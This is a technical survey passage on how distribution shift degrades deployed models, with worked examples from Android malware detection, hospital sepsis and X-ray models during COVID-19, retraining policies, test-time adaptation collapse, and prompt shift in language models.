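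I think both tests are useful, as long as nobody averages their scores. The older apps were also not always easy to classify. With 10% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.49 on them in Pendlebury and colleagues' experiment, far below its 0.83 in cross-validation, so a company that needs protection against old threats would learn something from the test. In the extended *TESSERACT*, Kan and colleagues accept that antivirus companies may want to check older threats and suggest separate test periods before and after the training data, but they leave the question open.

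### Longer archives: LAMDA and AndroTruth

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They trained several detectors on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for the in-distribution test. These are the results for the best one in distribution, a set of boosted decision trees called LightGBM:

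| | 2013–2014, held out | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

Almost all of the detector's errors were missed malware, and its false alarms became rarer. About 37% of the apps in *LAMDA* are malware, which breaks the third rule, but the share of malware affects F1 less when false alarms are so rare. At the error rates in the last column, F1 would be about 0.52 if half the apps were malware and 0.49 if 10% were.

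The averages hide large differences between years. The F1 for 2016–2017 has a standard deviation of 28 points across years and training runs. Repeated runs barely differed on the held-out apps, so the spread probably comes from a gap between the two years, with one near 0.9 and the other near 0.3. Haque and colleagues also selected the 4,561 input features using apps from every year, which let in information that developers in 2014 could not have had, such as which features would be common in 2020. The effect is probably small, since a model can't learn to use a feature that never varies in its training data. Kan and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting features from 2014 alone.

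The archives described so far rely on antivirus engines for their labels. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AndroTruth*, instead took labels from 276 technical reports by security companies and independent analysts. Their dataset has 8,172 malware samples from 187 families, dated 2016 to 2025, and the task is to name each sample's family. Two automatic tools that combine antivirus verdicts agreed on a name that contradicted the expert report for 25% of the samples both had named. Classifiers trained on the expert labels were about 97% accurate, but those trained on labels from antivirus engines reached 60% at most when scored against the expert labels.

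Label errors of this size make drift harder to measure. Bai and colleagues cite a rescan of the original Drebin malware in which about 19% of the family names had changed. A researcher comparing the old and new labels could mistake the antivirus engines' renaming for concept shift. Expert reports avoid some of these errors but arrive too slowly for monthly retraining. Only 29% of the AndroTruth samples appeared in a public report within 90 days of their first submission to VirusTotal, the service that collects the antivirus verdicts, and 28% took more than a year.

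The 97% comes from random splits that keep each family's share constant, so it is an in-distribution score. Splitting AndroTruth by year would be more realistic, but an earlier split year also means a smaller training set. The collection is already small, and 91 of its families have fewer than ten samples. An early cutoff also removes some families from the training data entirely, so a classifier can't identify them. Moving the cutoff in *LAMDA* changes the training set size even more, because each year adds up to 100,000 apps. Using training sets of equal size would solve the size problem, as it would for the Yearbook drift matrices.

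### When the shift responds to the detector

Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. They swap one function call for another, disguise their code, or alter the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Haque and colleagues give the example of SoumniBot, a trojan that obfuscates its manifest so that analysis tools can't read it properly.

Malware authors' attempts to evade detection undermine some of the methods in earlier sections. Rosenfeld and Garg defended their error bound by arguing that nobody chose the true labels to make a particular model fail. Malware authors come close to doing this, because they search for malicious apps that the detector will classify as harmless.

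Malware writers can also adapt in ways that increase the overlap while making the detector worse. For example, a malware writer might move a trojan's harmful code out of the app and have the app download it after installation. To a detector that inspects only the installed files, the app now looks like thousands of harmless ones. This is concept shift, yet a domain classifier would rate the new malware as more similar to the training data than the old. Onwuzurike and colleagues acknowledge that MaMaDroid can't model such downloaded code. They argue that adding a few useless calls would hardly change its features, but accept that a malware writer might evade it by copying the calling patterns of harmless apps.

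Active learning and abstaining may recover less performance against such apps than they did in the experiments above. Both select apps with low-confidence predictions, but a successfully disguised app is misclassified with high confidence. Labelling some apps at random would give a better chance of finding them.

Testing on archived malware may also overstate how long a detector would last. Malware writers were trying to evade the detectors of the time, and few would have been trying to evade a prototype that existed only in a research paper. Once a detector protects millions of phones, they have a reason to study it, so deployment itself may affect when the shift begins. Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate attacks on a classifier as an artificially induced worst case of concept drift, and argue that researchers should remove errors in dates and malware shares before measuring defences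 against such attacks.

None of these archives shows how much of the decline comes from evasion, because Android updates and changes in how developers write apps also alter the features. Evasion would produce the pattern in *LAMDA* of more missed malware and fewer false alarms, but a detector could also miss a new malware family whose author wasn't trying to evade it. To separate evasion from other causes, researchers would need to compare versions of the same malware from before and after its authors learned that a detector was catching it.

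## Hospital models when COVID-19 arrived

Every hospital has a date for its first COVID-19 case, whereas the malware archives have no single date on which apps began to change. Researchers can line hospitals up by the date of their first case and check what happened to a model's inputs, outputs and accuracy. These did not always change together.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients by their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. It used the same score threshold throughout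 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

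Some of this increase occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer patients, who were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The share reached 21% because the number of alerts also rose, by 43%.

These counts don't show whether the model became less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate its accuracy. An alert rate mixes correct and incorrect alerts:

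alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates a different sepsis model, using data in which 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The model issued alerts for 62% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and 12.4% of other patients (its false-positive rate). Overall, 14% of patients got an alert, and there were about six false alerts for every true one, even though the model's AUC was a respectable 0.86.

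Suppose this model's alert rate rises to 21%. There are two very different ways for that to happen:

- Sepsis becomes more common, and the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Then 17% of stays involve sepsis, and 51% of alerts are correct.
- Sepsis stays at 3.3%, and the false-positive rate rises to about 20%. Then only 10% of alerts are correct.

Many of the extra sepsis alerts in 2020 may have been correct. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found sepsis caused by the virus in 28.2% of stays by patients who tested positive for COVID-19. Wong and colleagues write that correct alerts could still have been unhelpful, because many hospitals designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

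### Chest X-rays before and during the first wave

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy as well as drift. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. A neural network predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from each image.

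From March 2020, cloudy patches in both lungs, which are typical of COVID-19 and had been uncommon, became much more frequent in the images, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. Both shifts were obvious to radiologists, but the network's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

A drift detector found the change after a delay. It represented each image by 512 numbers plus the network's 14 outputs, then compared two sets of images using maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two samples. Each comparison used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between them. When too few people came for X-rays, the researchers lengthened the periods until they had 500 images, so the drop in visits probably slowed detection further.

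The stable AUC doesn't show that the network handled COVID-19 well. The labels, which an algorithm had extracted from radiologists' reports, covered 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the F1 for some findings changed more.

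They tested the effect of sample size by adding images of men to one of the two sets. With 500 images in each set, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the added images made up half of the set. With 4,000 images in each, it fell below 0.05 once the added images made up 40%. A large radiology provider can collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

Sensitivity also depended on who the extra patients were. An extra 5% of people aged 18 to 35 was enough for detection, compared with 30% for people over 65. This may be partly because young people were rarer, so the extra patients nearly doubled their share, from 6% to 11%, while the share of people over 65 rose only from 62% to 73%. But extra inpatients were easier to detect than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were three times as common, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the differences.

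### A shift without a loss, and a loss without a shift

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's average loss by more than a preset tolerance, and as benign otherwise. The X-ray shift was benign when judged by average AUC.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed shifts that cannot change a model's performance because they leave its predictions the same. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers that represent each image as a list of 1,024 numbers, the features h. The last layer computes scores for five conditions as Wh + b. Adding a change δ to h leaves all five scores the same if Wδ = 0, which is true for 1,019 independent directions. The researchers moved the features different distances in such a direction to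 create six test cases. A monitor that compared the features raised an alarm in all six, and one that compared the scores raised none.

The researchers also applied 30 ordinary distortions, such as blur and rotation. The feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of them and the score monitor for 52%. The size of the change in the average predicted probability best predicted a rise in the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), but a feature-based measure best predicted a loss of AUC, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of decline matters. The distortions were artificial, and both classifiers were weak, falling short of the minimum average AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had set.

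Conversely, a model can lose performance while its inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a hypothetical model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines were available. After vaccination became widespread, the model would greatly overestimate the risk. This is a concept shift, because a vaccinated patient's X-ray may look just like an earlier patient's even though the chance of death is lower.

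In the Massachusetts records, Shappell and colleagues found that mortality from COVID-19 sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of their study to 14.9% in the last. A model that had learned the early rate would predict 334 deaths among 1,000 such patients in the last quarter, when 149 would occur. Some of this fall may come from changes in who got sepsis, which a monitor of the inputs might detect. But if vaccination lowered everyone's risk by the same proportion and changed nothing else, the monitor would not detect the change. AUC would hardly change either, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, call such cases silent failures, in which a model keeps producing predictions with no warning that they have become unreliable.

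### Seven hospitals in the Toronto area

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for shifts that cause harm. They used the records of 143,049 patients on general medicine wards, including some at Trillium's hospitals. Every 24 hours, their model, a recurrent neural network, predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. The drift detector compared the model's outputs before and after a possible shift, so it needed no labels.

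| Possible shift | Did the detector find one? |
|---|---|
| More men or more women | No |
| Younger patients | Yes, and more clearly the younger they were |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute care | Yes |
| From academic to community hospitals | No |
| From community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| A more sensitive troponin test, for heart damage | No |
| Changes in the number of BNP tests (heart failure) or D-dimer tests (blood clots) | Yes |
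| COVID-19, all pandemic data together | No |
| COVID-19, in a moving 14-day window | Yes, in April 2020 |

The two COVID-19 rows show how much the choice of time window matters. The change was visible in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown, but not when April was combined with later months.

The harm varied across patient groups. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The BNP change also lowered AUC by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. When a model moved from community to academic hospitals, AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over but rose by 0.07 for younger patients. Looking only at AUC would suggest that the model improved for the younger group, but their area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the few patients who die, fell by 0.26.

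Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by the drift detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The researchers report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02) compared with leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. This gain is implausibly large and may be a misprint. The model's AUC for the main groups of diagnoses was between 0.75 and 0.87, so even if updating brought it to 0.87, the unchanged model would have had an AUC of 0.43, worse than a random ranking. They also appear to have chosen the best update settings on the same months they used to measure the gain, which would overstate it. The study is therefore better evidence that updating helped than of how much it helped.

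### A test that can run every day

Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing. If a hospital runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month on independent samples, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit however often it runs. It has four steps:

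1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out data from before deployment and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper limit, U, and the true error rate exceeds it with probability at most δ_S.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, for how much extra error is acceptable.
3. As each new label arrives, compute a lower limit, L, on the average error rate since monitoring began. The probability that L is ever above the true average, at any time, is at most δ_T.
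4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the true average never exceeds the old error rate by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. An ordinary confidence limit does not have this property. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the actual error rate of a limit with a nominal rate of 10% quickly exceeded 10% when they checked it after every batch.

The guarantee covers any mixture of covariate and concept shift, even if the deployment distribution keeps changing. It requires a bounded loss, such as an error rate, and independent examples. Several predictions for the same patient would not be independent.

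The labelled patients must also resemble the rest for the estimated error rate to be accurate. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month and keeps doing so after women become 90% of its patients. If the model's error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, the estimate from the labelled patients is 9.2%, while the true rate is 18.8%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they applied, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful. This is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, so how different the images look is a poor predictor of whether a distortion is harmful.

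### How long detection takes

The test limits false alarms, but it does not promise a quick alarm when performance really falls. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, derive an approximate formula for the delay. One version of the lower limit after m labels is

L = observed error rate − (ln(1/δ_T) + ψ(λ)V) / (λm)

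where V is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) and the average of the outcomes before it. The analyst fixes λ in advance, between 0 and 1, and ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Suppose the error rate has risen to p, and let θ = U + ε be the alarm threshold. With enough labels, the observed error rate is close to p, and V is close to m × p(1 − p). Substituting these values and solving L > θ for m gives the number of labels needed:

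m ≈ ln(1/δ_T) / (λ(p − θ) − ψ(λ)p(1 − p))

In an invented example, a hospital model that predicts death within two weeks was wrong for 10% of 3,750 held-out patients. With δ_S = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin for sampling error of √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 3,750)), or 2 percentage points, so U is 12%. Adding a tolerance of 3 points makes the alarm threshold 15%. With δ_T also 0.05, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. The table uses λ = 0.35 and assumes that monitoring begins on the day of an abrupt shift.

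| Error rate after the shift | Labels needed | Days at 20 labels a day | Days at 5 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 655 | 33 | 131 |
| 25% | 151 | 8 | 30 |
| 35% | 58 | 3 | 12 |

An error rate of 25% is twice as far above the threshold as one of 20%, and the test needs less than a quarter as many labels to detect it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of a related method also shrinks as the rise in loss grows. A stricter limit on false alarms has a smaller effect, since reducing δ_T from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of labels needed from 151 to 232.

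With this λ, the test might never detect an error rate of 18%, because the denominator becomes negative. A smaller λ would detect it but would take longer to detect large rises. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use a lower limit that combines many values of λ, so the analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the rise.

### Late labels and slow shifts

The hospital can't know whether a prediction of death within two weeks was right until two weeks have passed, unless the patient dies sooner. With 20 labels a day and an error rate of 25%, the alarm therefore comes after 22 days instead of 8. Doubling the labels to 40 a day would shorten the wait by only about 4 days. Administrative delays lengthen it further, which is partly why Subasri and colleagues used 60 days of past data for each update.

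The hospital should wait the full 14 days for every patient before entering the outcome. If it entered each outcome as soon as it was known, it would record deaths first and survivors only after 14 days, so the early labels would contain too many deaths. The model's error rate would then look too high if the model is worse at predicting deaths than survival.

A late shift also takes longer to detect, because the test uses the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the hospital collects 400 labels over 20 days at the old error rate of 10% before the rate jumps to 25%. The average passes 15% only after another 200 labels. By the same approximation, the alarm comes about 650 labels after the jump, or 33 days instead of 8, not counting the wait for outcomes.

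A slow shift is even harder to detect. If the error rate rises steadily from 10% to 25% over the first 60 days of monitoring, it passes 15% on day 20, but the average error rate since monitoring began doesn't pass 15% until day 40. The alarm goes off around day 76, or around day 90 with the two-week wait.

To avoid this dilution, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. A test that starts after onset contains no old data to hide the change. The guarantee is weaker, however. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With one new test a day, an average of at least 1,000 days requires δ = 0.001, which raises the 151 labels to about 350. For the hospital, this would shorten the 33-day delay to about 18 days and bring the alarm for the slow shift forward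 from day 76 to about day 65. (The next section covers experiments that vary the pace of a shift.)

Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images and monitored a model's error with a test that used one true label per step. The average error passed the limit at step 600, but the test didn't raise an alarm until around step 800, even with a permitted false-alarm probability of 25%.

The paper's own method used 15 unlabelled images per step in addition to the labelled ones, and it raised the alarm around step 760, which cut the delay by about a fifth. A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled images, and the method uses these labels to estimate the error rate. It then corrects the estimate using the images that have both true and synthetic labels. A method that used no true labels from the deployment raised no alarm during the experiment.

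The correction keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid even if the second model is often wrong, as a model trained before 2020 might be about COVID-19. But poor synthetic labels can make detection slower than it would be with the true labels alone, because the method must allow for a wider range of possible estimates. In a test on a question-answering model, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest.

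## Models that keep updating while the data keep changing

Researchers who generate their own data stream can control when a shift happens, how quickly it happens, and the order in which different shifts arrive. A hospital, for example, can't choose when an epidemic starts or how fast it spreads. With this control, researchers can test a fixed model and a continually updated one under the same conditions and compare them.

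### Blending two distributions

MOA (Massive Online Analysis), a free software package for research on data streams, joins an old distribution to a new one with an S-shaped curve. The user chooses a midpoint t₀ and a width w. The example at position t then comes from the new distribution with probability

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(t − t₀)/w))

If the change has a midpoint of 5,000 and a width of 1,000, the new distribution supplies 12% of the examples at position 4,500, 50% at 5,000 and 88% at 5,500. A width of 1 makes the change almost abrupt. Any starting point for the change is a convention, because the curve rises gradually and the new distribution already supplies about 2% of the examples one width before the midpoint.

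As in the garden camera example, a fixed model's mean error is the same however quickly or slowly the data change, as long as the midpoint of the change falls halfway through the stream.

Researchers usually score models on such streams by the test-then-train method, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts the label of each new example, the evaluator records the loss, and only then can the model learn from the true label. The score is

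(1/T) × Σ loss(f_{t−1}(x_t), y_t)

where f_{t−1} is the model after the first t − 1 examples. Every example is new to the model when it makes its prediction, so there is no need for a separate test set. The method usually assumes that each label arrives immediately.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) used this scoring on streams of 10,000 examples in which the relation between inputs and labels began to change at position 5,000. The change was abrupt, spread over 1,000 examples, or recurring, with the old and new relations alternating every 1,000 examples. A linear classifier could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy spaced the retrainings evenly, another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%, and a third retrained when the ADWIN detector found a difference in average error between the older and newer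 parts of a recent window.

| Policy | Accuracy after an abrupt shift | After a gradual shift | After recurring shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above 27% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

The schedule did best after a single shift. The error alarm was slightly ahead when shifts recurred, but that difference was not statistically significant.

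The error alarm did badly partly because its threshold, 27%, was too low. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and an estimate from 200 predictions has a standard error of 3 points, so the threshold was only about one standard error above normal. The policy used most of its retrainings before the shift began. When each retraining took 520 steps instead of 11, false alarms could not trigger retrainings as often, and accuracy after an abrupt shift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. Slow retraining can also disrupt a schedule. If retraining is scheduled every 500 steps but takes 520, the system skips every second one.

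These differences disappeared when the model also made a small update after every labelled example. It then averaged about 77% under all four policies, including the one that never retrained. Dasari cautions that this may not hold for deep networks or when labels arrive late.

### A loan model from 2010 to 2018

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared similar policies on about 1.35 million real loans, of which 20% ended in default. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and then scored four policies on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018:

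- The fixed policy left the model alone.
- Yearly recalibration adjusted the predicted probabilities to fit the previous year's outcomes but kept the ranking of borrowers.
- Yearly retraining fitted a new model to the previous three years of loans.
- The drift-triggered policy measured how far the inputs had moved from recent years. It did nothing after a small shift, recalibrated after a moderate one if the probabilities had become inaccurate, and retrained after a large one.

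They measured discrimination by AUC and calibration error by the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. Their measure of instability, called volatility, is the average yearly change in both:

V = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ (|A_t − A_{t−1}| + |C_t − C_{t−1}|)

where A is AUC, C is calibration error and T is the number of years. Each retraining cost 5 units and each recalibration 1.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
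|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 60.8% | 3.5 points | 3.2 points | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 60.8% | 2.6 points | 4.2 points | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 66.1% | 2.5 points | 3.1 points | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 64.1% | 3.2 points | 2.9 points | 12 |

The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, yet it achieved about 62% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining. Those updates cost 7 units at the stated rates, so the policy's reported cost of 12 units probably includes the initial training, which the fixed policy's cost leaves out.

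Recalibration improved the average probabilities but made them less steady. Each correction was fitted to one year's outcomes and applied to the next year's loans, so it could be wrong whenever conditions changed again.

The evidence that the drift-triggered policy is the most stable is weak. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, and the confidence intervals for volatility overlap widely. The fixed policy's interval, 3.3 to 7.8 points, doesn't contain its own estimate, probably because the resampling scrambled the order of the years. Volatility also counts improvements as instability. When they counted only declines, yearly retraining was the most stable policy (1.4 points, compared with 1.7 for the drift-triggered one).

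The experiment also assumes that last year's defaults are known in time for this year's update, but a real lender would have to retrain on older loans or incomplete outcomes.

### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using only the unlabelled inputs that it has to classify. Tent, a standard method for image networks, processes one batch at a time:

1. The network rescales its internal features using their averages and spreads in the current batch instead of those from training.
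2. It predicts a probability for every class.
3. The method computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p log p, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class.
4. A gradient step adjusts the scale and shift settings of the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy. The next batch then goes through the adjusted network.

Lowering entropy makes predictions more confident, whether or not they are right. If a network gives a foggy picture of a wolf a 60% chance of being a dog, the update tends to strengthen "dog". Updating can still help overall when most predictions are right, but the mistakes also affect the network that makes the next predictions. A network that gave every picture the same label with complete confidence would have zero entropy, so minimizing entropy does not prevent that outcome.

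### A benchmark long enough to show collapse

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built the continually changing corruptions benchmark (CCC) to test how well models adapt over long streams of images. Each image is an ImageNet photograph with two kinds of damage, such as blur and snow. Over the stream, one kind fades in small steps while the other grows, and then a third kind begins to replace the second.

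The researchers chose the combinations so that a standard network that never adapts would keep roughly the same accuracy throughout: 34% on the easy streams, 17% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones. So if an adapting network gets worse over time, harder images are unlikely to be the cause. The benchmark has 27 streams of 7.5 million images each, covering three levels of difficulty, three paces and three orders of corruption. The pace depends on the number of images at each step (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000). A transition in a medium stream takes 34 steps on average, which is 34,000 to 170,000 images depending on the pace.

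| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Updates batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues say that a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the network that never adapts. Tent collapsed at every level, and so did CoTTA, even though CoTTA restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. Updating only the batch statistics avoided collapse because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

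ETA adapts only to confident predictions that differ from its recent average. It had looked stable on an older benchmark of 750,000 images, with 43.8% accuracy, but it collapsed on the longer streams. EATA adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their original values. It avoided collapse in this table, but a vision transformer using EATA scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

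### Why resetting worked

RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after only about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had improved. A reset therefore lowers accuracy briefly but removes all the accumulated errors. Accuracy on the tuning data varied little across a broad range of intervals, from 46.0% with resets every 500 batches to 46.7% at 1,000 and 46.4% at 2,000. It fell to 42.1% at 125, which left too little time to adapt.

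Press and colleagues also reproduced the collapse in a two-dimensional example. When the data had strong noise in a direction nearly unrelated to the classes, adaptation first reached an accurate setting, then moved past it to one with lower entropy and lower accuracy. In a real network, they found that the adapted weights grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed, so limiting their size would come too late to prevent the collapse.

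### Resetting only when needed

According to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), resetting a network at fixed intervals makes accuracy drop sharply after each reset, and no single interval is likely to suit every stream. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) instead reset when the network's predictions become concentrated in fewer classes than usual. They reset only the later layers, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and the more unusual the concentration, the more of these layers they reset.

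Lim and colleagues tested this with ROID, a 2024 method that keeps mixing the original weights into the adapted ones. With fixed resets, ROID's accuracy was 49.7% on the easy streams, 40.1% on the medium ones and 15.4% on the hard ones. With the new resets and two smaller additions, it was 51.4%, 42.8% and 22.2%. They had tuned their settings on a small part of one hard stream, which may have helped slightly.

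The timing of resets mattered more when the shifts were irregular. On hard streams with one order of corruptions, fixed resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When the length of each corruption was random, fixed resets lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%. Full resets also discard knowledge that could be useful when a corruption returns. Over 20 repetitions of the same four corruptions, ROID averaged 38.0% without resets, 37.2% with fixed resets and 41.6% with the new method.

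Some newer methods still collapse. REM, from 2025, scored 66.2% on the easy streams and 58.0% on the medium ones with a vision transformer, the highest scores in that comparison. On the hard streams it scored 11.0%, lower than the 14.8% the transformer scored without adaptation.

### What pace changes

An abrupt shift and a gradual one can cause the same number of extra mistakes in a model that keeps updating. Suppose the updates take effect 100 examples late, and the full shift would add 20 percentage points to the error rate of a model that never updated. If the shift is abrupt, the updating model makes 20 extra mistakes over the next 100 examples and then recovers. If the data instead change steadily over 1,000 examples, the model is usually a tenth of the shift behind. If error grows in proportion to that lag, the error rate is about 2 points higher for 1,000 examples, which also adds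 20 mistakes.

The slower shift spreads the same mistakes over more examples, so error never rises as high. In a stream that keeps changing, a slower pace also lowers the average error because there are fewer shifts per million examples. A fixed model has the extra 20 points of error once the shift ends, whatever the pace.

The results from Lim and colleagues on the medium CCC streams show the same pattern for the stable methods. These are averages over the three orders of corruption:

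| Method | 1,000 images per step (fastest) | 2,000 | 5,000 (slowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 16.9% | 16.8% | 16.9% |
| ETA | 17.9% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| RDumb | 37.7% | 39.5% | 41.1% |
| ROID | 38.8% | 40.5% | 42.1% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 41.1% | 42.8% | 44.6% |

The first row is flat because the benchmark is designed to hold that network's accuracy steady. ETA's results show that extra time does not help a method prone to collapse. On the slowest streams, its accuracy ranged from 3.4% to 28.4% depending on the order of the corruptions.

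The timing of resets matters more when the data change quickly. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) fully resets the model when the entropy of its predictions changes unusually. Compared with resetting at fixed intervals, this raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the fastest medium-difficulty streams but only 0.5 points on the slowest. Each of these streams had one million images, too few to rule out a later collapse.

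A slow shift is also easier to miss, as the detection delays in the hospital example suggested. In Dasari's experiment, ADWIN triggered only 30% of the available retrainings when the shift was gradual and the model did not update between retrainings. The fixed schedule, which did not depend on detection, worked about as well for gradual shifts as for abrupt ones.

Another reason the loan study's drift measure could miss a slow shift is that it compares each year's loans with those from roughly the previous three years. Suppose the measure rises by 0.01 for each year between two sets of loans. Each yearly comparison would give about 0.02, below the 0.034 threshold for any action, even though the loans from 2018 would differ from those of 2009 by about 0.09. To detect this kind of shift, the lender would also need to compare new loans with the model's original training data.

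## Language models after their training data end: new prompts and newer facts

A language model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, while its users and the world change. New users write prompts unlike those in its training data. This is mostly covariate shift, because a good answer to any given prompt stays the same. Events after the training cutoff can also cause concept shift. For example, "Who is the president?" may have a new right answer after an election.

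### Prompts divided by time, user group and place

WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Its users got free access in return for letting researchers use their data. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 to build a test framework called LENS. They kept 479,000 English prompts, each with the OpenAI model's first reply, and divided them in three ways:

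- By time, into twelve buckets of equal size, which they call months.
- By user group, into eight groups that depend on how early a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day.
- By place, into nine cities, states and regions, such as Tokyo, California and Krasnodar Krai.

They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) to imitate the OpenAI replies. Training each model separately on 27 sets of up to 10,000 prompts produced 81 fine-tuned models. Pairing the training sets with test prompts from other buckets gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user group and 72 for place.

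Each setting also has a reference model trained on other prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

### MAUVE as a measure of overlap

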